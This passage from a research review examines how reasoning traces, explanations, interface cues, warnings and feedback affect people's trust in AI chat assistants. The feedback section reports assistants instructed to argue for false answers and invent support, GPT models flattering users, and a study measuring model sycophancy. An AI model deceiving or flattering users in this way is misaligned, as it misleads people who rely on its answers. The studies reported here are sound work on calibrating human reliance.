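| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed about two thirds of the contradictions and inventions but only four in ten omissions. If the model never considered what kind of lease the tenant has, for example, the tenant would have to notice that the trace doesn't mention it. Omissions were also the most common fault when the researchers examined ordinary reasoning from six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the samples. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

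People also reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded confident. They reported one in 40.5% of cases when it used words such as "definitely" and "clear", compared with 50.4% when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps". These rates seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The verdicts were also moral judgements, on which people have their own opinions. Because the researchers asked directly whether there was an error, people probably looked harder for one than they would in everyday use.

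In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) used factual questions instead. They showed 68 people six answers each, with reasoning that was either sound or flawed. People accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. A closing sentence about the model's certainty made a bigger difference. People accepted 96% of answers when the model wrote that it was sure of its reasoning and 84% when it wrote that it was unsure. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared with the answer, after a delay or only when the user pressed a button.

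The example in the paper suggests that the 86% does not reflect overreliance. The question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model correctly answers no in both versions. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still concludes that it is not on the West Coast, so anyone who accepted that answer was right to do so. The experiment shows that people take some notice of bad reasoning, but it does not show that this helps them reject wrong answers.

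### Arguing for an answer or giving the reader something to check

A model can usually argue for a wrong answer as well as for a right one, so the mere presence of an argument is not evidence that the answer is correct. The argument may still persuade users, as explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources.

An explanation helps users check an answer if it includes a claim they can test without relying on the model. Suppose a model tells a tenant that the notice period is thirty days. If it adds, "This assumes that you rent month to month in Northfield," the tenant can check both facts against the lease. If it adds only that "thirty days is the standard period and gives both sides time to plan," the tenant has an argument for the number but no such facts to check.

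Palod and colleagues tested another approach, a two-sided explanation that argues both for and against the answer. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates and gave each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The AUC in the table is calculated from the first two columns, as in the badge example, and the last column shows what the paper calls false trust.

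| What people saw with the answer | Right answers judged right | Wrong answers judged right | AUC | Share of answers judged right that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.531 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.575 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.605 | 41.9% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.580 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.604 | 40.9% |

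The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Its figures only partly support this. One-sided explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. But people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones. The full trace also matched the two-sided explanation on AUC, and the answer alone produced the most false trust. With only 200 judgements in each group, differences of this size could easily be chance, so the study is a weak basis for ranking the formats.

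Two-sided explanations had the lowest false trust largely because they made people more cautious, which suits a model that is wrong half the time. If the model were right 95% of the time and people reacted the same way, then out of 100 answers, users with two-sided explanations would accept about 0.4 fewer wrong ones than users with full traces, but reject about seven more right ones. Two-sided explanations would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about twenty times as much harm as accepting a right one did good.

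Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They judged 87% of the answers right when they found the full trace helpful, and 36% when they did not. The published figures imply that about 55% and 44% of these answers, respectively, were actually right. The perceived helpfulness of a trace was therefore a weak cue to whether the answer was right, and participants reacted to it far too strongly.

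A larger experiment found no benefit from showing reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people ten logical reasoning questions like those used in American law school admissions, with help from an AI that answered five correctly.

| What people saw | Their own right answers (out of 10) | Their estimate of that number | AUC of confidence in their answers | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
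| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 0.586 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 0.587 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 | 0.562 | 3.80 |

The summary raised trust but improved neither people's scores nor their ability to tell which of their own answers were right. The full trace group's poor result is harder to interpret because the group differed in two other ways. The researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's full trace is not available, and people had to press a button to see the model's answer. Either difference could have lowered the scores.

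### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

The tenant may know something that the assistant does not, such as an unusual clause in the lease. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people use such knowledge well. The 752 participants played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates, using ten past decisions as a guide. For the first 20, both the participants and the AI had ratings of the candidate's education and experience. For the last 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined the right decision. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

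Participants decided once on their own and again after seeing the AI's recommendation, and they earned money for correct decisions. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw a brief version of reasoning by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third saw a longer version.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, extra information | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
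|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Longer | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People sensibly agreed with the AI less once they knew more than it did, but those who saw reasoning adjusted less and gained less from the extra rating. They may have gained less partly because their decisions were already better, since the paper reports that reasoning slightly improved decisions when people and the AI had the same information. The longer reasoning did not raise agreement significantly more than the brief version, whereas in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident.

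Reading the AI's steps more carefully would not have solved this problem. The reasoning could be sound for two ratings and still lead to the wrong decision because the third was missing. Participants had been told exactly what was missing, which is more help than a chat user normally gets, but seeing the reasoning still drew them towards the AI's view.

### Whether a better layout helps

A better layout might make the faults in long traces easier to find. Felder and colleagues built two interactive displays for traces from DeepSeek-R1. One divided the trace into four large boxes, one for each phase from defining the problem to the final answer, and the other set out the same phases along a timeline. Readers could open a phase to see its steps and then the original text. In a test, people described the model's strategy more accurately with the displays than with raw text, and found the work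 less tiring.

That result is encouraging, but the test had only 18 participants and three questions. One question was how many hair clips someone sold in total after selling 48 one month and half as many the next, which most readers could answer without seeing a trace. The test measured understanding of the model's strategy, but a person can understand a strategy well and still accept a wrong answer.

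In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) directly tested how well people find errors in reasoning. They showed 50 participants the same problem with six formats of reasoning, some of which contained a planted error. With plain numbered steps, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound versions. Most preferred a format that set out a plan before carrying it out, but with that format participants located only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the sound versions.

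Each person judged only one example of each format, so these percentages are based on few cases. People could also compare the six versions of a problem, which a chat user cannot do. The reasoning was only about four steps long, so the high score for plain steps may not apply to a trace of thousands of words.

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of layout. The researchers turned explanations into argument graphs, in which boxes hold short claims and coloured lines show which claims support or oppose others. About half of the 204 participants saw the graphs, and the rest saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points. Each person answered 15 puzzles, read an explanation for each and could then change their answer. Five of the explanations argued for a wrong answer.

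On verbal logic puzzles, people who saw graphs followed wrong explanations less often, by 14 percentage points overall and 20 on the hard puzzles. But on visual pattern puzzles, people who saw graphs corrected the AI's errors 23 points less often and rejected its right answers 19 points more often than people who read text.

This is probably because a box in the graph of a word puzzle holds a claim that the reader can compare directly with the puzzle, whereas with a visual pattern the reader has to match an abstract description to the shapes. There were also faults for readers to find. When the researchers examined the explanations before the experiment, half of those for wrong answers drew a faulty conclusion and 43% contained false evidence, while almost none of those for right answers had such faults. Everything needed to find the faults was on the screen. A graph of the tenant's answer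 could show how the model got from the city to the notice period and then to a date, but the tenant would still have to look up the law to check the 30 days.

Users were more satisfied with the text on word puzzles and with the graphs on visual ones, but in both cases the format they preferred helped them less. A designer who chose a layout by asking users which they liked would have picked the wrong one both times, and would also have picked the wrong one from the formats that Lim and colleagues tested.

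## Layout, capability labels and standing warnings

Before the tenant types anything, the window shows an empty text box, perhaps some suggested questions, a product name, a few icons and a warning that the assistant can make mistakes. Because these cues stay the same whatever the tenant asks, they have an AUC of 0.5, like the "80% accurate" notice, and cannot separate a wrong number of days from a right one. They can still inform the tenant's beliefs about what the assistant can do, who provides it and how often it goes wrong.

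### The empty box and suggested prompts

An empty text box correctly shows that users can type a request and get a reply, but not which requests are worth making. It also leaves many real functions hidden, in Gaver's terms. For example, the box doesn't show that settings can change how warm ChatGPT's replies are and how many emojis they contain, which OpenAI's help pages describe. Nor does it show that some subscribers can exchange text messages with a part of the product called a "dot", which OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* for 28 October 2026.

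The box also produces false affordances, because it accepts every request equally easily, which suggests that the assistant will handle them all equally well. For example, a teacher can paste a pupil's essay into ChatGPT and ask whether ChatGPT wrote it. The reply looks like any other, but OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT may make up the answer.

*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) goes beyond classing actions as possible or impossible. It borrows Jenny Davis's idea that a technology can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, and that the strength of this push depends on the user and the circumstances. The paper uses "affordance" to mean what a feature communicates to the user, which is closer to Norman's "signifier". In its terms, the empty chat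 box allows almost any request, while a suggested prompt encourages a particular one.

Their model treats a person and an AI system as a feedback loop, like a room and its thermostat. The interface presents the system's output to the user and collects the user's response, which shapes the next output. An analyst lists the users' circumstances, picks a design feature, works out what it encourages or discourages, and then asks how that effect changes with repetition. In their chat example, a layperson asks for medical advice through an interface with human-like features such as a profile picture and a typing indicator. They expect these features to make people less critical of a wrong answer and readier to reveal private information. They also ask whether people come to see the system as more mechanical with familiarity. They leave these hypotheses for others to test. Only about a quarter of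 the 27 articles they reviewed on harmful AI interfaces mentioned long-term effects, all briefly.

A suggested prompt such as "Summarise my lease" can make a hidden function perceptible. If the developer suggests only tasks that the model does well, a user who clicks on one also has a better-than-average chance of getting a good answer. The risk comes with the user's next question, because Vafa and colleagues found that people extrapolate from one answer to others. A good summary might make a tenant more confident in the model's answer about the notice period, which is a different kind of question. To detect this, a designer would have to look at what people go on to ask and how far they believe the replies, as well as counting clicks on suggested prompts.

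### Names and lists of functions

The name "Astra for Law", which OpenAI lists among its products, indicates a subject, whereas "dot" conveys almost nothing. A tenant might guess that a legal product does better on leases than a general one. That may be true on average, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is reliable.

The same is true of labels that grade a system. ChatGPT's voice mode offered "intelligence levels" called Instant, Medium and High until OpenAI dropped them, according to *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések*, the Hungarian edition of its release notes. Such a label can help someone choose a mode, but it can't help them choose between answers.

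Icons in ChatGPT's input bar show whether web search or "deep research" is on, and OpenAI explains that without search the model relies on what it learned in training. A tenant whose city changed its rules last month can use the icons to tell whether the assistant could have found the new rule, but not whether it actually found it.

In July 2026, Mao, Shi and colleagues tested how a list of functions affects people's beliefs (*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, 2026). They had 270 American Reddit users install a browser extension that added an "AI Assistant" panel to a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines. About half saw a panel with one function, a summary of the post. The rest saw a summary, topic tags and a fact-check, under a header stating that there were three functions. Within each group, about half also saw a short note on why the assistant had produced its output. The researchers prepared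 all the text in advance and checked its accuracy.

People who saw three functions listed rated the assistant as more versatile, with a standardised effect of 0.40, the only effect that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect on perceived intelligence was 0.13, and the list had no reliable effect on how human-like the assistant seemed or on trust in its ability, honesty or concern for the user. The explanatory note had no reliable effect on any measure. The list therefore made functions perceptible without much inflating other beliefs about the assistant. However, people were already quite trusting, rating the assistant's ability at 5.4 out of 7 on average.

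Participants who thought the assistant more versatile also thought it more intelligent, and those who thought it more intelligent had more trust in its ability, its honesty and its concern for the user. Among people who found it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human-like had more trust in its concern for the user, but not reliably more in its ability or honesty. Everyone gave these ratings in a single survey, so they don't show what caused what. If seeming more versatile raised perceived intelligence as much as the correlation implies, the longer list should have raised it nearly twice as much as it did, though chance could explain the shortfall.

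All the assistant's output was accurate and participants did not have to act on it, so the experiment could not show whether the list changed reliance or calibration. Participants also saw the panel only once, and a first impression can't predict what users will think of the listed functions after trying them every day.

### The look of the page

Layout can affect what kind of source users think they are dealing with. A page of search results lists several sites and lets the user choose among them, while a chat window presents one reply and invites another question. When Li and Aral presented AI text as an ordinary search result, people became more willing to share it, but it was unclear whether their trust in it changed.

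A logo can give users an accurate belief about who provides a system and still mislead them about its reliability, as in the study by Hannig and colleagues, whose participants noticed fewer errors in their university's chatbot than in ChatGPT. By default, the university's chatbot ran GPT-4o, the same model that powered ChatGPT during the survey. When the researchers gave both systems 50 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the university's chatbot got 25 wrong and ChatGPT got 19 wrong. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the users' impression that the university's chatbot made fewer mistakes.

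The university's chatbot also lacked a warning in the chat window, which may explain the result just as well as the logo does. But people said they were about equally careful with both systems (4.18 out of 5 for the university's and 4.13 for ChatGPT). Their answers to the questions about carefulness did not correlate well with each other, so this is only weak evidence that ChatGPT's warning made no difference to how people checked.

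### Describing a model's limitations

A developer can also explain a system's weaknesses before people start using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 British adults and a program that classifies photographs of moles as harmless or cancerous. The program was not a chat system, but its users also had to judge when it was reliable. Each person judged 15 predictions. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a picture of the areas that had influenced the result.

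People received one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three showed two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth showed one of each and also explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal, although the mole was the same. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the program's performance, which they scored in six ways.

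Examples made little difference, whether they showed confident or unconfident predictions. Explaining the limitation had no effect on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for how trusting people were to begin with, but it did affect ratings of individual cases. People who learned of the limitation differed from those who saw no examples in how well calibrated their trust was on three of the six performance measures, and their accuracy estimates on four. The paper calls these differences inconsistent.

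Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand. Each person saw one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust was calibrated, and the introduction added about 3%. Part of that gap arises because the program did better on some sets than on others. Even if everyone had rated every set at 70%, the distance between their ratings and the program's actual performance would have varied from set to set. The gap was much smaller in the trust ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%.

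The researchers found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but this was a weak test because they could not fit a reliable statistical model of how it changed. Their measure also compared people's ratings with the program's overall performance on a set, so someone who gave all 15 predictions the same rating could have scored well without telling right predictions from wrong ones.

The limitation itself was hard to apply because people could not tell from a photograph whether a slight rotation would have changed the result. A tenant who learned that an assistant often confuses neighbouring cities' rules would at least know what to check.

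### The line under the box

Hannig and colleagues record that in 2025 the line under ChatGPT's text box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Please check important information". OpenAI's help page gives similar advice and recommends treating ChatGPT as a first draft rather than a final source. *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, a news report on an interview given after the release of GPT-5, quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that such advice could end only when the system is "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". Under that policy, the advice applies to every subject until the model meets that standard in all of them, so users cannot learn from it where the model is already reliable.

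The warning line can tell users only that errors happen, but experiments suggest it can do more than lower trust in every answer. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 questions with answers written by GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were true, a third had small planted errors and a third had large ones. About half the participants saw a warning on every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

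| Answers | Average accuracy rating without the warning (1–5) | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Small errors | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Large errors | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The same warning appeared on every answer, but it lowered belief only in the false ones. Like Kim and colleagues' randomly placed hedges, it probably made people read more critically, and readers could spot some of the errors from the text alone. One false answer changed the colour white to neon green and described a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

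The warning helped only slightly with subtle errors. People rated 32% of the answers containing them as inaccurate when they saw the warning, and 25% when they did not. If 5 in 100 answers contained such errors, the warning would help people catch about one more error in every 300 answers. That would still be worth having if the warning had no drawbacks, and in this experiment it did not reduce belief in true answers. But it did not make people less likely to share false ones.

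Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured reliance more directly. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from American law school admissions tests and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was often wrong by design, and could change their answers. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the user's full situation.

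To test whether people could tell good advice from bad, the researchers took the cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer and divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people followed both equally often. On the logic questions, the reminder significantly raised this ratio. The other two interventions, which highlighted uncertain words or left the final answer for the user to work out, did not raise it significantly. On the jars, the reminder did not improve the ratio and only made people move less towards the model's number.

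This difference fits the idea that a standing warning helps only when readers have another way to check the advice. A logic question contains everything needed to test the advice, but nobody can count jellybeans hidden behind others. Similarly, the tenant can't check the number of days without opening another source. This explanation is tentative because each person answered only two questions of each kind, and even on the logic questions the reminder did not significantly improve the share of right answers.

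In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. In one study, the standard line that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. In another, measures meant to counter AI misinformation made people more sceptical of AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of particular false claims. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance. A warning can make people more sceptical without making them check answers more or rely on them less. For example, someone may agree that chatbots make mistakes and still use an answer without checking it.

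Making the disclaimer more prominent may not help much. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold one, so the question evidently didn't measure what it was meant to. Todkar also reports that some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. That would be a serious drawback, but the only evidence is a few written comments.

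### Whether people stop noticing

Participants typically took about ten minutes to finish Bo and colleagues' study and about sixteen to finish Nahar and colleagues', whereas a regular user sees the same warning for months. The best evidence on repetition comes from computer security. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a security warning weakened by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition, faster than it did for ordinary software screens. People who recognised a message from one website were also less likely to read a similar one on another, so a user who has learned to ignore one assistant's warning may ignore the next assistant's too.

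Attention to a warning recovers after a period without it, but a line that is always on the screen never allows such a period. The model by Ibrahim and colleagues can account for this because it lets the strength of a design feature's push change over time. They suggest that repeated use will often strengthen a push, as when a feed that encourages scrolling comes to demand it, whereas the security research suggests that repetition weakens the push of a warning.

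### Warnings that appear only sometimes

Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only when error rates are high, and Hannig and colleagues suggest alerts when users ask for medical, legal or financial advice. Because these warnings appear for some questions and not others, they can give users some information about reliability. The amount depends on how much accuracy differs between questions that trigger a warning and questions that don't.

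Suppose a tenth of the questions a model receives are legal, and it answers 85% of those and 95% of the others correctly. A warning on every legal answer would then appear on 25% of all wrong answers and 9% of right ones, giving an AUC of 0.58. The other three quarters of wrong answers would carry no warning, and users might take its absence as a sign that an answer is reliable. Among legal answers the AUC would still be 0.5, because all of them carry the warning. After ten questions about the lease, the tenant would have seen it ten times, so for this user a topic warning would differ little from a standing one.

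To set such a warning well, a developer has to recognise the topic even when the user doesn't name it. For example, "My landlord wants me out by Friday" raises a legal question without using legal terms. The developer also needs the current model's error rate on that topic, measured on actual users' questions and updated whenever the model changes. Finally, the warning should depend on how much harm an error would do. A developer can guess that legal mistakes do more harm than mistakes about football, but can't tell whether this tenant is just curious or about to send a letter based on the answer.

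Difficulty might be a better trigger for a warning than topic. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* explains that errors are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are complex or specific, or when the answer depends on recent information. The tenant's question could fit all of these descriptions. A program could look for such features before the model answers, but the developer would have to know how much each one raises the error rate. Models are not always good at judging difficulty in advance, as *Beyond Calibration* found with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics. A warning based on the model's confidence after it answers is a confidence display with a single cut-off, and it will miss the same errors as other such displays.

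A warning is the wrong remedy when the tenant has not named the city, because it only tells the tenant that the answer is unlikely to be right. The assistant could ask for the city, which would make a right answer more likely.

When a warning is appropriate, its wording matters too. "Notice periods differ between cities, so check that this rule is for yours" gives the tenant something specific to look up, which "can make mistakes" does not. The review by Blanchard and colleagues provides some support for specific warnings. In one study it covers, describing where an AI system tended to fail helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. But none of the reviewed studies varied the subject matter to see whether people check a legal or medical answer more carefully than an everyday one, so it is unclear how much a warning that only names the topic would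 help.

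## Feedback, checking and learning from use

People can test a door immediately, and it will work the same way tomorrow, so they soon learn how far to trust the cues on doors. A flat plate, for example, nearly always means push. Chat users could in principle learn in the same way. If they regularly found out which answers were right, they could work out how far to trust a percentage, a hedge or a citation, even if the designer had calibrated it badly.

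To learn whether a cue indicates a reliable answer, the tenant has to see the outcome soon, connect it with the cue, and use the same model next time. Chat often provides none of these conditions, whereas doors provide all of them without anyone planning it.

### Learning to read a confidence score

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) created nearly ideal conditions for learning. The 200 participants watched one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, they saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could only use the score to judge the answer.

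| Confidence score | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Well set | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to read well-calibrated ones. But among people shown a reversed score, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% had still not learned to read it by the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

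Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two numbers. When the display reads c, the person believes that the AI is right with probability v, where

ln( v / (1 − v) ) = b + w · ln( c / (1 − c) ).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to the score. After each outcome g, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both change in proportion to the surprise, g − v:

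b rises by η₁(g − v), and w rises by η₂(g − v) · ln( c / (1 − c) ).

The learning rates η₁ and η₂ differ from person to person. An error at 90% confidence lowers both a user's general trust and their responsiveness to the confidence score.

The confidence score in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones far better than chat models' scores do. The way it was generated implies an AUC of about 0.998, whereas even the better chat models have an AUC of about 0.80. With a weaker score, right and wrong answers appear at every level of confidence, so people need to see many more outcomes to learn how confidence relates to accuracy.

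People also often keep the same estimate of an AI's reliability after learning whether it was right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each of 30 tasks, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its chance of being right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate did not change. Some of these unchanged estimates may be sensible rather than a failure to learn. Suppose a person is 80% confident and gives that belief the weight of ten past answers. By the study's Bayesian benchmark, one right answer should raise their confidence only to 82%, a change many people would round away, while one wrong answer should lower it to 73%. Participants were indeed more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from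 what they had expected.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Someone who asks for a short program can run it and see an error message within seconds. Running it catches many mistakes and links them to the answer that caused them, though a program can run without errors and still skip the last row of a spreadsheet. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that feedback on financial or dietary advice often comes late, and that a failed job application has many possible causes. On historical questions, feedback may never come. A patient whose cold clears up learns little about whether the advice was good, because most colds clear up anyway. A tenant who asks for help with a notice letter can even learn the wrong lesson, since a landlord who wants the flat back may accept a letter that gives too little notice.

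Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test how much feedback matters. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with an assistant. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and a consistently wrong one never did. In the fifth, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in that conversation.

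| Experiment and last question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: person unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: person unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: person confidently right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: person confidently right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: person confident, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People learned to tell a good assistant from a bad one only when they received feedback. In experiment 3, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded 48% of people and the helpful one persuaded 38%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

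The 67% who switched were all making a mistake. They had been about 95% sure of a right answer, and gave it up for a wrong answer from an assistant that had been right four times. Without feedback, an assistant with the same record persuaded only 38%. In terms of Li and Steyvers's model, feedback had changed people's general trust, b, but they had no score to help them spot that the fifth answer might be wrong. Feedback can therefore protect people from a bad assistant while leaving them more exposed to a good assistant's occasional errors.

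People also mostly began by trusting the AI and lost that trust when they saw errors. Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, people adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human's 50% of the time. A good record did not significantly raise either rate in the planned test.

People without feedback did resist some falsehoods. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But they did not hold the false answers against the assistant later. Across all four experiments, the AI was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, by about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Conversation therefore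 exposes errors mainly on subjects that users already know, which are not the ones they usually ask about.

Several features of the experiments probably made people easier to mislead than they would be in ordinary use. The questions were so hard that a separate group got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers told the assistants to argue for an assigned answer and allowed them to make things up, whereas most errors in chat are unintended. Participants weren't paid for right answers, although such payment made people more accurate in the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. On the other hand, five short conversations in one sitting give people little time to learn, and the feedback was either authoritative or absent, whereas real users get something in between, such as a friend who doubts the answer.

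### Learning about a model that changes

Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 partway through because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the position it was arguing for, nearly always when that position was false. On the questions used in all four experiments, it did so in 4.6% of conversations in which it argued for a false answer. GPT-5 never abandoned its position in 702 conversations. GPT-5 also flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. A user who had learned to challenge GPT-4.5 and see whether it abandoned its position would have lost a rare but useful sign of error after the switch, and could have mistaken GPT-5's firmness for accuracy.

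Behaviour can also shift within a single conversation. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built a display to help users notice this. They chose six traits of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), romantic tone, sophistication and roboticness. For each trait, they ran the model with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to show its opposite, then subtracted the average internal activations in the second case from those in the first. The result is a direction v in the network's internal space. If a is the activation just before the model replies, the trait's score is

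s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²,

which measures how far a extends along v. The interface drew the scores as a wheel, updated them after every message and marked the trait that had changed most.

In the experiment, 246 people chatted with the model for ten minutes and then rated its traits. Their ratings were closer to the model's average scores with a display than without one (a standardised effect of 0.36), and closer with the updating display than with a fixed one (0.32). People who never saw a display became more confident that they could predict the model, but no more accurate.

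These gains are modest, and the researchers measured accuracy against the same scores that the display was based on. The result shows that people took in the display, but it is weaker evidence that they understood the model better. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" after a conversation in which its empathy score was negative throughout. The researchers treat this as a misjudgement, though it may have been a fair description of the replies. Correctness is also not one of the six traits, so the tenant's wheel could stay still while the number of days was wrong. A rise in sycophancy might be a reason to doubt an answer, but the study did not test whether answers became less accurate when it rose.

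### How people question answers in practice

When feedback is missing, users can still ask for evidence or object. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 assistant answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. (This is Ahana Biswas, not the Shreyan Biswas of the belief study.) An AI model classified the users' replies. When users were responding to something checkable, 28.7% of their replies asked for support for it or disputed it.

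Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 70% of answers or more. That tenth included 14.0% of conversations about technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. Users most often see failures quickly when getting technical help, so the pattern fits the contrast between code and history, although the study did not test that explanation.

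The wording of answers had little influence on whether users asked for support or raised objections. Hedged answers drew slightly more requests for support than objections, while other features, such as disclaimers, were followed by both about equally often. Users also had little to inspect, since about 32% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% figure is probably too high, because a small audit found that only two thirds of the phrases the software flagged were real appeals to authority.

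Such records cannot show whether the user clicked a source, looked elsewhere, privately doubted the answer or was right to object. "Are you sure?" counts as a check, although it goes back to the model that may have made the mistake. Biswas and Lin also had to leave out answers that received no reply, so the data omit both the tenant who reads the number of days and posts the letter and the one who closes the window and phones a housing adviser. Laboratory logs can capture some of this. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded what people did on a screen that also included a search engine.

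### Prompts to check

Many people don't check an AI's answers unless something prompts them to. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where its accuracy was low.

An interface can ask for the user's own answer before it shows the model's. Researchers call features like this cognitive forcing functions. According to the review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in one-off decisions they reduce overreliance more reliably than explanations, but three of them failed in an experiment with 373 people on violence risk in psychiatry. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

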